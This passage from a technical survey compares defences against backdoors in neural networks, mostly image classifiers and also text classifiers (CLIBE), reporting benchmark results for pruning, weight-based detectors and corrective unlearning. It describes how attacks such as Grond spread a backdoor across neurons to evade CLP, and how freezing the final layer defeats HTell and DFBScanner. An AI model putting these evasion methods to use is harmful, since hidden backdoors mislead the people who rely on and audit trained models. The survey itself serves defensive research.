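In *BackdoorBench*, Wu and colleagues tested 12 attacks, including SSBA, against 16 defences, using poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%, four network architectures and four datasets. They focus on trends in the paper and publish the result for each attack-defence pair in an online leaderboard. With a ResNet and a poisoning rate of 5%, most defences greatly weakened most backdoors without much loss of BA.

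The poisoning rate affects each pruning method differently. With Fine-Pruning, the remaining ASR rises and then drops sharply as the rate increases, as it does with plain fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues investigated this pattern by applying plain fine-tuning to networks backdoored with the clean-label attack of Turner and colleagues. At a poisoning rate of 5%, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had few errors to correct and hardly changed the weights. At 10%, the network classified only 92% correctly, which left more errors to drive changes in the weights.

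If the same applies to SSBA, the backdoor should be easier for Fine-Pruning to remove at its usual poisoning rate of 10% than at 5%. CLP mostly leaves more of the backdoor at higher rates, so its success on SSBA at 10% is more impressive. ANP worked relatively well at all five rates, apart from a few attacks. Against an attack that adds the same wave pattern to every image, it deleted 328 neurons at a poisoning rate of 5% and 466 at 10%, so the number of deleted neurons depends on the poisoning rate as well as the trigger.

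Before any defence was applied, SSBA, WaNet and BppAttack generally had a lower ASR in a version of VGG than in networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it to later layers. A removal test on VGG may therefore start from a weaker backdoor. ANP relies on batch normalisation layers, which rescale the outputs of neurons, so it cannot run unchanged on networks without them.

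Most defences also did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with fewer classes or smaller images. Wu and colleagues conclude that researchers should test defences on larger datasets. Much of the evidence on varying triggers still comes from CIFAR-10, which probably makes the defences look more effective than they would be in practice.

In a still larger comparison, Dunnett and colleagues tested 16 removal methods against eight attacks in 122,236 experiments. Performance varied considerably with the settings, and most of the newer methods did not substantially improve on two early ones in overall performance or consistency.

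### Twelve attacks under default settings

Xu and colleagues tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. SSBA was not among the attacks, but IAD, WaNet and BppAttack were. They used a poisoning rate of 5% by default and mostly kept the settings that came with each defence's code. A real defender who does not know the trigger might well do the same. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the four pruning defences left the following ASRs:

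| Attack | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP | RNP | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 | 33.9 |
| Blended | 100.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 58.0 | 39.7 |
| IAD | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| WaNet | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| BppAttack | 18.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 | 7.4 |
| Narcissus | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 | 84.5 |

The varying triggers were the easiest to remove. Xu and colleagues suggest that faint triggers need stronger internal features, which could explain the results for WaNet and BppAttack but not for IAD, which has a visible pattern and was the easiest of all to remove. In all three attacks, the attacker also controls training, and the table does not separate the effect of that control from the effect of varying the trigger.

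Narcissus, a clean-label attack, survived removal best. Its trigger exploits features of the target class itself, so a defence that deletes those features would also damage the network's ability to recognise that class. Narcissus therefore tests a different weakness from the one SSBA tests.

Results vary widely between defences around these means. BadNets has a mean of 33.9%, but ANP removed it almost completely, while Fine-Pruning left most of it. On this dataset, ANP is the only one of the four defences that reduced all of the first five attacks in the table to 3% or less. Against BadNets, CLP left half of the ASR and lowered BA from 93.1% to 89.0%, so it had deleted useful channels and missed part of the backdoor.

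Xu and colleagues repeated some of the tests on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic sign images, and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They used ResNet-18 again for GTSRB and a newer network, InceptionNeXt, for ImageNet. The table shows the ASR after CLP.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 49.0 | 0.5 | 64.9 |
| Blended | 0.5 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| IAD | 0.7 | 14.6 | 84.5 |
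| WaNet | 2.1 | 18.1 | 99.8 |
| BppAttack | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

The CIFAR-10 results alone suggest that CLP handles varying triggers better than patches, but the traffic-sign results suggest the reverse for the same type of network. On ImageNet, CLP fails on BadNets as well as on IAD and WaNet, so variation alone can't explain the poor results there. The default threshold may not suit InceptionNeXt, since Zheng and colleagues had found that the best threshold differs between networks. BppAttack is an exception to these mixed results, since its ASR after CLP was 2.3% or less on all three datasets.

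The most consistent defence was FT-SAM, which fine-tunes the whole network and does not score individual neurons. It reduced the success rates of BadNets, the blended attack, IAD, WaNet and BppAttack to below 3% on all three datasets. Xu and colleagues had to shorten its training on ImageNet because the default schedule cut BA to 46.5%. On the traffic signs, FT-SAM lowered BA by 6.4 to 7.4 points for the three attacks with varying triggers, compared with 1.6 for BadNets and 2.6 for the blended attack. However, the networks with varying triggers started with a higher BA, and all five networks had a BA between 91% and 96% after the defence.

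In SSDT, the attacker again controls training, and the triggers vary between images and affect only images from certain classes. All four pruning defences reduced its attack success rate (ASR) to 3.3% or less on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its ASR was still 76% after FT-SAM and 94% after CLP. Plain fine-tuning reduced the ASR of IAD, WaNet and BppAttack to 3.4% or less on CIFAR-10, but left BadNets at 44.0% and the blended attack at 99.6%. A low ASR after Fine-Pruning on IAD, WaNet or BppAttack, whose triggers also vary, is therefore weak evidence that its pruning step found the neurons responsible for the backdoor.

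Xu and colleagues also designed an attack that spreads its effect across many neurons, and it survived all four pruning defences.

### Why the studies disagree

CLP's measured success against BadNets on CIFAR-10 can depend heavily on details unrelated to the trigger. Zheng and colleagues measured a remaining ASR of 1.4%, while Xu and colleagues measured 49.0%, although both used a 3×3 patch and a ResNet-18. Zheng and colleagues poisoned 10% of the data and Xu and colleagues 5%, but when Zheng and colleagues tried 5%, CLP still reduced the ASR to 6.4%. Zheng and colleagues also trained with a learning rate of 0.1 for 150 epochs, while Xu and colleagues used 0.01 for 200. Nobody has isolated the cause, but Veldanda and Garg's finding about Fine-Pruning makes the training settings a plausible explanation.

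The two BadNets results differ by more than most triggers do within a single study. A study that trains one network per attack therefore can't show whether a backdoor is hard to remove because of its trigger or because of the particular network. To find out, researchers would need to train several networks for each trigger, with different settings, and compare the ranges of results.

Tuning explains some of the disagreement about Fine-Pruning. On the CIFAR-10 patch, Zheng and colleagues chose the pruning ratio that performed best and reduced the attack success rate to 3.0%. Xu and colleagues used the default and reduced it only to 71.7%, even though they gave the method 2,500 clean images instead of 500. For SSBA, the studies also differ in which parts of the method they applied. Li and colleagues reported pruning without fine-tuning, and only they found that SSBA clearly resists the method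 while the patch does not. Their result may well be correct for pruning by activity. The other studies added fine-tuning, which sometimes removed SSBA on its own.

The type of score may also matter. Fine-Pruning scores neurons by their activity in one layer, while ANP and CLP score them by sensitivity in every layer. If some of the neurons SSBA relies on also respond to ordinary images, pruning by activity would miss them, but a sensitivity score could still identify them. That would reconcile the original pruning test with the success of ANP and CLP on Tiny ImageNet. It remains a conjecture, because the two studies used different datasets and no one has tested all three scores on the same SSBA network without fine-tuning.

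In IAD and WaNet, the attacker controls training and teaches the network to reject wrong triggers, which may produce a distinct internal detector that a pruning method can find easily. SSBA's attacker cannot add this step, so a defence that works on IAD or WaNet will not necessarily work on SSBA. However, backdoors are not always easy to remove when the attacker controls training. DFST, another such attack, discourages the network from relying on simple features, and Xu and colleagues found that it kept an ASR of 93.8% after Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10.

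## Finding sample-specific backdoors by examining the weights

The removal experiments measured defences mainly by the fall in attack success rate (ASR). With sample-specific triggers, researchers can also compare each triggered image with its clean original to see which neurons carry the backdoor. Defenders don't have these pairs, but some detectors don't need them and instead look for traces of a backdoor in the weights.

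### Measuring each neuron's response to the trigger

The standard measure is trigger-activated change (TAC), which Zheng and colleagues introduced alongside CLP. For channel k, Xu and colleagues define it as

TAC = (1/N) Σ ‖fₖ(x) − fₖ(G(x))‖,

where the sum runs over N clean images, fₖ(x) is the channel's output for image x, and G(x) is the same image with its trigger. The output is a small grid of numbers, and the double bars measure the distance between two such grids. If the trigger changes the output by 3 on one image and by 5 on another, the TAC is 4.

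*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that keeps the sign, averaging fₖ(G(x)) − fₖ(x). The two versions should give largely similar values for a patch, because the same pattern tends to push a neuron's output in the same direction each time. They may differ for sample-specific triggers. If the triggers raise a neuron's output by 3 on half of the images and lower it by 3 on the other half, the version without the sign gives 3 and the signed version gives 0. Iwahana and colleagues justify their average by noting that the same trigger tends to activate similar neurons on different images, which may not hold for SSBA.

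Even in the first version, the average alone can't show whether the same neurons respond to every trigger, which matters for SSBA. A neuron that changes by 10 on one image in ten, and not at all on the others, has the same TAC as a neuron that changes by 1 on every image.

TAC cannot serve as a defence because calculating it requires the trigger. A defender who could add the trigger to any image could more easily retrain the network on triggered images with their correct labels.

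### A few prominent neurons

Xu and colleagues plotted the TAC of 512 neurons near the end of a ResNet-18 for a range of attacks. Even for attacks designed to be hard to see, the values were much higher in backdoored networks than in clean ones, and some neurons stood out from the rest. They then deleted every neuron whose TAC exceeded a threshold. For each of ten attacks, they found a threshold that removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. The neurons that carried these backdoors were therefore largely separate from those the networks needed for ordinary images.

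Xu and colleagues designed a training procedure that hides a backdoor from CLP. After each pass through the training data, it calculates CLP's upper limit on each channel's amplification and replaces the weights of outlier channels with the layer's average. Repeating this spreads the backdoor over many neurons. They did not test SSBA, but a further experiment covered three other attacks with varying triggers: IAD, WaNet and BppAttack. The procedure made little difference to whether these attacks survived ANP, although it helped BadNets and the blended attack to do so.

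The researchers' own attack, Grond, combines this procedure with a faint perturbation that is the same for every image. Deleting Grond's high-TAC neurons also reduced BA, so even someone who had the trigger could not cleanly separate the backdoor from the rest of the network. A backdoor can evidently spread through a network without a sample-specific trigger.

In one test, Xu and colleagues replaced Grond's fixed perturbation with one calculated separately for each image, but kept the limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel value. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

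| Perturbation | No defence | After CLP | After FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every image | 98.0 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Different for each image | 69.3 | 46.6 | 24.6 |

CLP reduced ASR by about a tenth for the fixed version and a third for the varying version. Varying the perturbation made this backdoor weaker and easier to remove. SSBA might behave differently, since it hides the same string in every image.

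### Footprints in the image, the features and the weights

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, a study from October 2026, measures three kinds of trace, or footprint, left by ten attacks. The input footprint is the visible or measurable change to the image. The feature footprint is how far apart the network's internal responses to triggered and clean images are. The parameter footprint is how much the backdoor depends on particular channels. The main tests use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The study shares two authors with the work on Grond, so it isn't fully independent evidence.

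| Attack family | Input | Feature | Parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch and blended (BadNets, blended) | Low to mixed | High | High |
| Imperceptible (WaNet, BppAttack) | Low | Mixed | Mixed to high |
| Adaptive (Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend) | Mixed | Low | Mixed |
| Clean-label (Narcissus, Grond) | High | Low to mixed | Low |
| Supply-chain (DFST, DFBA) | Mixed | High | Mixed to high |

The adaptive attacks are designed to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network. In the supply-chain attacks, the attacker controls training or edits the weights directly. No family leaves a small trace in all three places. Attacks that changed the image less tended to leave a larger trace in the weights, but the relationship was weak: the rank correlation within each dataset averaged −0.28.

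WaNet and BppAttack have slightly lower ratings for parameter footprint than the fixed triggers, but the individual measures are less consistent. The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results at a 5% poisoning rate. UCLC is CLP's upper limit on how strongly a channel can amplify its input.

| Network | TAC | UCLC | TAC-UCLC product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 6.1 | – |
| BadNets | 3.9 | 6.6 | 16.2 |
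| Blended | 3.1 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| WaNet | 10.7 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| BppAttack | 8.5 | 9.4 | 21.0 |

TAC is the highest value in the last convolutional layer. At this poisoning rate, TAC was higher on all four datasets for WaNet and BppAttack than for either fixed trigger. On Imagenette, it was 64.0 for WaNet and 15.3 for BadNets.

UCLC is the highest value across all layers. WaNet's was barely above the clean network's, which seems to conflict with CLP's success against WaNet on CIFAR-10. But CLP compares channels within each layer, so it can find an outlier that a network-wide maximum would miss because all the values in that layer are low.

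The last column combines the two measures. A channel can amplify its input strongly without responding to the trigger, or respond to the trigger without much influence on the answer. The TAC-UCLC product is high only for a channel that does both:

TUP = (TAC in the backdoored network / TAC in a clean network) × UCLC.

Suppose the trigger changes a channel's output by 6 in the backdoored network and by 1.5 in a clean network trained on the same data. The ratio is 4. If the channel's UCLC is 2, its TUP is 8. The study then averages TUP over all the channels in the last convolutional layer.

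Dividing by the clean network's response makes a large difference for WaNet. Its TAC was higher than that of BadNets on all four datasets, but its TUP was lower on all four. Warping an image apparently changes internal responses even in a clean network, which inflates the TAC. The reversal may also be partly due to one measure using the layer's maximum and the other its average. Both WaNet and BppAttack still had a higher TUP than the blended attack on every dataset, so TUP picked up these backdoors despite the variation between images.

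These figures have several limits. The ten attacks include neither SSBA nor IAD, and attackers using WaNet or BppAttack normally control training. TAC also varies with the poisoning rate. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, it was 3.9 at a rate of 5% but 8.0 at 0.3%, almost as high as BppAttack's at 5%. Averaging can also hide a backdoor that uses very few channels. DFBA, which puts its backdoor in one channel per layer, had a TAC of 413 on CIFAR-10 but a TUP of only 10.2.

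The study defines TAC and UCLC for convolutional channels. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, lack these channels, so the study has no parameter measurements for them. In the transformer it tested, WaNet had an ASR of only 22% and BppAttack 3%, so there was little of either backdoor to measure.

### Estimating the response from clean images

According to Iwahana and colleagues, the scores that existing pruning methods use often disagree with TAC, which leads those methods to select the wrong neurons. They therefore estimate TAC from clean images, in the layer just before the final classification. For each class k, they look for the smallest shift s in that layer that would make the network assign every clean image to k:

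minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)·(s + h(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j,

where h(x) is the list of neuron outputs in that layer and wₖ holds the final weights for class k.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the most difficult clean image scores 6 points lower for "bird" than for its own class. If the difference between the two classes' weights has length 2, a shift in the best direction closes the gap by 2 points per unit, so it must be 3 units long to close it completely. If poisoning has doubled that length to 4 and the gap is still 6 points, a shift of 1.5 units is enough.

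Backdoor training tends to make clean images easy to move into the target class, so the shift for that class should be unusually short. To detect a backdoored model, the method looks for a class whose shift is a statistical outlier. To remove the backdoor, it then fine-tunes the network to classify clean images correctly even with the shift added. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the shift for the target class correlated strongly with the true TAC.

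The method uses one shift for all images, and its formal description assumes that the attacker adds the same pattern to each. It can still work on a sample-specific backdoor if the different triggers have similar effects in the last layer before classification, as the shared-feature hypothesis predicts. That layer is the best place to estimate the shift, because Ahlers and colleagues found that a single average correction worked for IAD only at the last point they tested.

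### Scaling or perturbing the weights

Few detectors calculate parameter importance in the strict sense of how much each weight or neuron matters on given data. Most detectors that examine the weights either change them and observe the effect on predictions or look for unusual values in the last layer. These detectors don't identify which weights to delete, but they can show whether a sample-specific backdoor leaves a trace in the weights.

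IBD-PSC detects triggered images by multiplying some of the network's parameters by a constant greater than 1 and classifying the same image again. The prediction tends to stay the same, with high confidence, if the image is triggered, and is more likely to change or become less confident if the image is clean. IBD-PSC amplifies whole layers at a time, so it doesn't need to score individual neurons.

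IBD-PSC also judges each image separately, so the triggers don't need to have anything in common. It should therefore respond to SSBA much as it does to a patch, provided that both push the network strongly towards the target class. Xu and colleagues list the method as suitable for triggers that vary, but in their tests it failed to detect Grond. Grond's trigger is the same in every image, so variation can't have caused that failure.

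*CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) detects backdoored text classifiers by searching for a small change to the weights that activates the backdoor without its trigger. ANP relies on the same effect in image networks. CLIBE's main tests use backdoors whose triggers vary from text to text. Some attacks add sentences written to suit each text, while others rewrite the text in a particular style or sentence structure.

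Suppose the model classifies comments as toxic or non-toxic. CLIBE takes a few ordinary toxic comments and searches for a small change to the weights of one layer that makes the model call them non-toxic. It then gives the altered model other toxic comments and calculates, for each one,

LD = score for the target label − highest score for any other label.

If the change has activated a backdoor, the model labels nearly all of these comments non-toxic by a similar margin. In a clean model, the change works less consistently on comments that were not used to find it, and the margins vary widely. CLIBE measures this spread by the entropy of the margins, which is low when they are similar. It repeats the test for every pair of labels and flags the model if the lowest entropy falls below a fixed threshold.

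Across 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean models, the average F1 score was above 0.95. F1 combines the hit rate with the share of flagged models that are backdoored, and its maximum is 1. The method was less sensitive to weaker backdoors, with a hit rate of 80% when the ASR was 82%.

For fixed triggers, Zeng and colleagues added CLIBE to a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger. Among models with long fixed phrases as triggers, this cut the share missed from 30% to 20%. CLIBE can therefore find some backdoors that the other method misses, but the test doesn't show whether it detects fixed phrases more easily than varying triggers. CLIBE searches for a combined change to many weights rather than ranking them by importance, so the result reveals little about which weights the backdoor needs.

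### Checking only the last layer

Two detectors from 2026 take milliseconds per model because they examine only the network's final layers. Every image passes through these layers, whatever its trigger looks like, so a detector that works there doesn't require information about the trigger.

The first is HTell, which Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*. It skips most of the network and feeds random numbers straight into the final part, called the head. For each class i, it calculates the average probability over N random inputs:

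rᵢ = (1/N) Σ pₙᵢ.

A clean network should spread its answers to random inputs fairly evenly across the classes. Poisoning tends to enlarge the range of internal responses that the network assigns to the target class, so it classifies more of the random inputs as that class. If a ten-class network gives "bird" an average probability of 0.6, HTell would probably flag the network and identify "bird" as the target.

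The second is DFBScanner, which Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) present in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. It works without running the network. For each class, it calculates up to 62 statistics of the final weights and biases, such as their average, spread and total size, and averages the chosen statistics into one score. It then compares the list of class scores with the average list for clean models, and flags the network if they differ too much.

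Using several statistics helps because backdoors don't all change the final weights in the same way. In one SSBA network, the target class stood out because it had a longer tail of low weights, which a detector looking for a high average would miss.

Both papers include SSBA in large test sets but don't report a separate detection rate for it, though we can infer something about it from their totals. The DFBScanner tests on CIFAR-10 used ten attacks and ten target classes for each type of network, so ten of every hundred backdoored models contained SSBA. The table compares the overall results with a separate test on eight kinds of patch.

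| Network | Patch models found | Models found, all ten attacks | SSBA models found, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 32 of 32 | 100 of 100 | 10 |
| GoogLeNet | 32 of 32 | 100 of 100 | 10 |
| PreactResNet-18 | 31 of 32 | 99 of 100 | At least 9 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 32 of 32 | 96 of 100 | At least 6 |
| CNN6 | 8 of 32 | 66 of 100 | Unknown |

For the first three networks, DFBScanner detected SSBA about as reliably as patches. It was weakest on CNN6, a small network with two final layers, where it missed three-quarters of the patch models. Yu and colleagues think the traces become diluted when a network has several such layers. The type of network mattered more than whether the trigger was fixed. In the full CIFAR-10 test, DFBScanner wrongly flagged 7% of the clean models as backdoored.

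A similar calculation works for HTell. It missed 40 of 3,710 backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, and the design of the test implies that 371 of the 3,710 contained SSBA. Even if all 40 misses were SSBA models, HTell found 331 of the 371, or 89%. It detected at least 95% of patch backdoors on each of five types of network and, overall, falsely flagged 2.1% of clean models. In the same study, Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger, did well on BadNets but failed on more complex attacks. Overall, it found 47% of the backdoored models and falsely flagged 15% of the clean ones.

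Yu and colleagues also tested HTell on LOTUS, an attack that divides the images into groups and gives each group its own trigger. An older detector called DQ, which looks only for a class with unusually high average weights, found 31 of 32 patch backdoors in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 but only 1 of 10 LOTUS backdoors, while HTell found all 10 LOTUS backdoors. An attack with several triggers can therefore evade a simple statistic of the final layer's weights but still be detected by a broader test of that layer.

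Both detectors work without images but need example models to set their thresholds. HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored models, and DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones. DFBScanner's examples covered all ten attacks, including SSBA. When Yu and colleagues used examples of only a random half of the attacks, its hit rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% to 88.2%. Most of DFBScanner's success therefore seems to extend to attacks missing from its examples.

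An attacker who controls training can evade both methods by training a clean network first, freezing its final layer and then adding the backdoor to the earlier layers. This lowered HTell's hit rate on CIFAR-10 to 10.7% and DFBScanner's to 11.7%. Moving HTell's random inputs one block earlier raised its hit rate to 92.1%. An SSBA attacker who only supplies poisoned data can't freeze any part of the victim's network, so this weakness matters more for attacks such as IAD and WaNet.

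The same research group developed both detectors and trained most of the test models at a 10% poisoning rate. HTell missed no patch backdoors in ResNet-18 networks at that rate, but it missed 2 of 16 at 1%. A weaker sample-specific backdoor might also be harder to find.

### Comparing importance across participants

Fisher Discrepancy Cluster and Rescale (FDCR) is a federated learning defence that does use parameter importance. It uses Fisher information to estimate how important each parameter is on each participant's data, then groups the participants by how they differ and treats the outlying group as malicious. This is closest to model detection, but FDCR assesses participants' updates before they enter the shared model and can't examine a finished model by itself.

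Comparing the raw updates would be less informative, because two participants' updates can differ in many weights with almost no effect on the predictions. Fisher information emphasises the differences that do affect predictions. Wu (2026) sets out the general theory in *Towards a Data-Parameter Correspondence for LLMs*, where the Fisher information matrix measures the distance between models.

FDCR should work well against a patch trigger, because the weights that detect the patch should be important for the attacker and unimportant for everyone else. The same should be true of SSBA if its triggers activate a shared feature. Otherwise, averaging over the attacker's images would dilute the importance of each weight, as it does in SSD.

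Honest participants also differ from one another. If one has mostly photographs of birds and another has mostly photographs of trucks, different weights will matter to each. FDCR has to distinguish the attacker's unusual weights from these ordinary differences, which becomes harder the more SSBA's importance is diluted.

### Looking at activity instead of weights

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* presents Beatrix, a detector that examines the network's activity rather than its weights. It checks whether an image carries a trigger and can also identify the target class. For each image, it multiplies the outputs of pairs of channels to find which channels are active together. It then compares the results with those for clean images that the network assigns to the same class.

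Suppose two channels are each often active on clean images of birds, but almost never at the same time. A triggered image that activates both will stand out, even though neither channel's output is unusual by itself.

On backdoors with varying triggers, Beatrix had an F1 score of 91.1%, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method. The paper reports that Beatrix also detects SSBA, which suggests that SSBA's triggers share some effect inside the network. However, Beatrix could detect that effect even if it were spread over too many channels to prune.

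## Experiments that start from a few known poisoned samples

Most of the defences tested so far start from clean images or from the weights alone. A defender who has found some of the poisoned training images also has examples of the trigger. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "corrective unlearning" for removing the effects of all the manipulated data after finding only part of it. SSD, which shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known poison than to other data, is a natural candidate for this task, but researchers have tested it almost entirely on triggers that look the same in every image.

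### Why retraining fails

Retraining a model without the unwanted data is the most reliable way to meet a person's deletion request, but it works on poison only if the defender has found nearly all of it. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) therefore does not count retraining as the gold standard for poisoned data. Goel and colleagues added a few white pixels to the corner of 500 CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set, and relabelled them all to one class. They then retrained the network without the images they treated as known, which ranged from 10% to 100% of the poison. Retraining helped only when they knew at least 80%. At 70%, 150 poisoned images remain, twice as many as Turner and colleagues needed to create a patch backdoor on CIFAR-10.

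Goel and colleagues measured the share of triggered test images that the network classified correctly, so replacing one wrong label with another did not improve a defence's score. By this measure, SSD worked when only 10% of the poisoned images, or 50, were known. Methods that continue training on the remaining data tend to make the network relearn the backdoor. SSD avoids this because it edits the weights directly and uses the other data only for comparison. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100.

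They suggest that SSD can remove the patch because only a few weights link it to the false label. In their test, a few weights were about 800 times as important for the known poison as for the comparison data. At a 1% poisoning rate, the ratio could not exceed 100 if the known images were typical and the comparison data still contained all the poison, so at least one of these conditions did not hold. When they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, no ratio reached 200 and SSD did not help.

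As in a semantic backdoor, the images with swapped labels are unedited. However, nothing distinguishes the mislabelled cats from other cats, whereas green cars share a colour the network can learn. SSD's failure on cats and dogs is therefore weak evidence about how it would handle green cars.

### A steadier score and a way to choose the threshold

In *Potion*, the fullest test of importance-based removal in this setting, Schoepf and colleagues made two changes to reduce the damage. The first is a new importance score, XLF. The loss-free version of SSD scores a weight by its effect on ‖f(x)‖², the squared size of the network's output for image x. XLF leaves out the square:

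Ωᵢ(D) = (1/|D|) Σ |∂‖f(x)‖/∂θᵢ|.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the squared size is 2‖f(x)‖ times the derivative of the size, so the older score counts images with larger outputs more heavily. If changing one weight alters the output size equally on two images with output sizes 10 and 2, the older score counts the first image five times as heavily, while XLF counts both equally. Schoepf and colleagues found in a simulation that squaring produced more extreme scores, including the near-zero ones that can cause errors in SSD.

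The second change, Poison Trigger Neutralisation (PTN), is a search for the threshold α. Goel and colleagues had chosen SSD's settings by giving equal weight to accuracy and to the share of known poisoned images whose predicted label changed. Both measures can mislead. Some randomly chosen poisoned images already belong to the target class, so their predicted label should not change. Accuracy is misleading if the data used to measure it contain undiscovered poison, because a repaired network that correctly classifies a poisoned frog as "frog" is marked wrong if the attacker labelled it "bird".

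PTN sets SSD's threshold using only the known poisoned images. It starts with a high threshold, so that SSD changes few weights, then lowers it in small steps. It stops when the share of these images that still receive the attacker's label falls below a fifth of its original value. With ten classes, about a tenth of the images should keep that label because it is their correct label, and the rest of the margin is for safety. The search calculates the parameter importances only once. On CIFAR-10, XLF with PTN took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining.

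The stopping rule works only if repairing the network's behaviour on the known images also repairs it on the undiscovered ones. That assumption is reasonable for a patch trigger. But if a network used separate weights for separate groups of sample-specific triggers, PTN might stop after dealing with the groups found in the known images and leave the others intact.

### Results on a fixed patch

Schoepf and colleagues used the same white-pixel patch, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first two columns of figures are averages over cases where the defender knows 10% to 100% of the poisoned images. "Restored" is accuracy on triggered images, as a percentage of what a network trained without poison achieves.

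| Method | Restored (%) | Accuracy lost (points) | Restored from one known image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.2 | 0 | 18.2 |
| Retraining | 40.7 | 0.0 | 19.5 |
| SSD | 83.4 | 5.7 | 18.2 |
| SSD with PTN | 87.5 | 3.8 | 18.2 |
| Loss-free SSD with PTN | 92.5 | 2.6 | 60.6 |
| XLF with PTN | 93.7 | 1.4 | 68.0 |

Of the four importance-based methods, XLF with PTN restored the most correct labels and did the least damage. Even when the defender knew every poisoned sample, it restored only 94.5% of correct labels, while retraining restored almost 100%. Undiscovered poison is therefore not the main reason that XLF with PTN fell short of 100%.

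The result from a single known image is less reliable because it depends on how quickly PTN lowers the threshold. Larger steps tend to overshoot the stopping point and dampen more weights. XLF restored 50% with a very small step and 81% with a large one. With more known images, step size changed the result only from 92.7% to 95.6%.

In *MUBox*, Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) tested an easier case, in which the defender knows all 5,000 poisoned images in a CIFAR-10 training set. SSD removed a backdoor triggered by a 4×4 corner patch and kept accuracy high. The poisoning rate was 10%, as is usual for SSBA, so SSD can succeed at that rate, at least when the defender knows all the poisoned images and could leave them out of the comparison data. But when they used SSD to forget 1,000 ordinary images chosen at random from all classes, overall accuracy fell from 93.2% to 50.1%, probably because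 those images shared no distinctive feature and therefore didn't depend on a small set of weights that other images didn't use.

### A sine wave and a moving patch

Schoepf and colleagues also tested two other triggers on a vision transformer, with the same settings as their CIFAR tests. One was a sine wave laid over the whole image, with an amplitude of 10% of the maximum brightness. The other was a patch in a random corner. They used Imagenette, which has ten classes, and the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The table shows the percentage restored, with the accuracy loss in percentage points in brackets. Both SSD and XLF used PTN.

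| Dataset and trigger | No removal | Retraining | SSD | XLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, fixed patch | 12.6 | 25.8 | 86.0 (4.7) | 97.3 (0.5) |
| Imagenette, sine wave | 14.3 | 26.2 | 28.8 (0.2) | 80.8 (2.1) |
| Imagenette, random corner | 56.3 | 65.4 | 74.7 (12.4) | 97.7 (1.6) |
| ImageNet, fixed patch | 11.0 | 39.8 | 68.1 (2.2) | 70.8 (0.4) |
| ImageNet, sine wave | 43.9 | 65.1 | 75.7 (6.2) | 68.0 (0.7) |
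| ImageNet, random corner | 53.8 | 70.6 | 69.7 (4.6) | 96.9 (0.5) |

The starting points differ, so the final figures are not directly comparable. With the random-corner patch, the network already predicted the correct label more than half the time before any removal, so it had learned the backdoor only partially. The share of the missing accuracy that each method recovered is a fairer measure. On Imagenette, XLF recovered 97% for the fixed patch, 95% for the random corner and 78% for the sine wave, while SSD recovered 84%, 42% and 17%, respectively.

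Moving the patch therefore made little difference to XLF, but spreading the trigger over the image made removal harder. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that a sine wave is more entangled with the image's content than a separate patch is. SSBA also covers the whole image, so it might cause the same difficulty. But the sine wave is identical in every image, so this result doesn't show what would happen if the pattern also varied from image to image.

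The random-corner patch is a weak stand-in for SSBA, which has no fixed pattern. The patch always has the same pixels, and only the corner it appears in changes. A vision transformer divides the image into squares and applies the same weights to each one, so a feature that detects the patch in one corner can detect it in another.

When the defender knew only one poisoned image, no method removed any of the moving-patch backdoor, whereas XLF restored 72% for the fixed patch on Imagenette. A defender who has seen one version of a trigger may therefore be unable to remove the others. But the moving-patch backdoor was weak to begin with, so the failure may have another cause.

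The benchmark includes neither SSBA nor a semantic trigger. Adding SSBA images may not be enough, because the benchmark poisons at most 2% of CIFAR-10, and a network may not learn SSBA at that rate. At SSBA's usual rate of 10%, undiscovered poison could keep SSD from identifying the backdoor's weights. An ImageNet subset would be a better place to start, because SSBA worked there at 2%.

### Later methods have moved away from parameter importance

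Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025), in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, tried to explain when such methods fail. They classify corrupted data by how much of it the defender knows about and by its regularity, meaning how much the corrupted examples have in common. Images that share a patch are highly regular, while images with random wrong labels are not. Potion assumes that the corruption sits in a small set of weights, which is plausible only when regularity is high. Potion reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 89.9% to 53.1%, averaged over three types of corruption (a patch, swapped classes and random labels).

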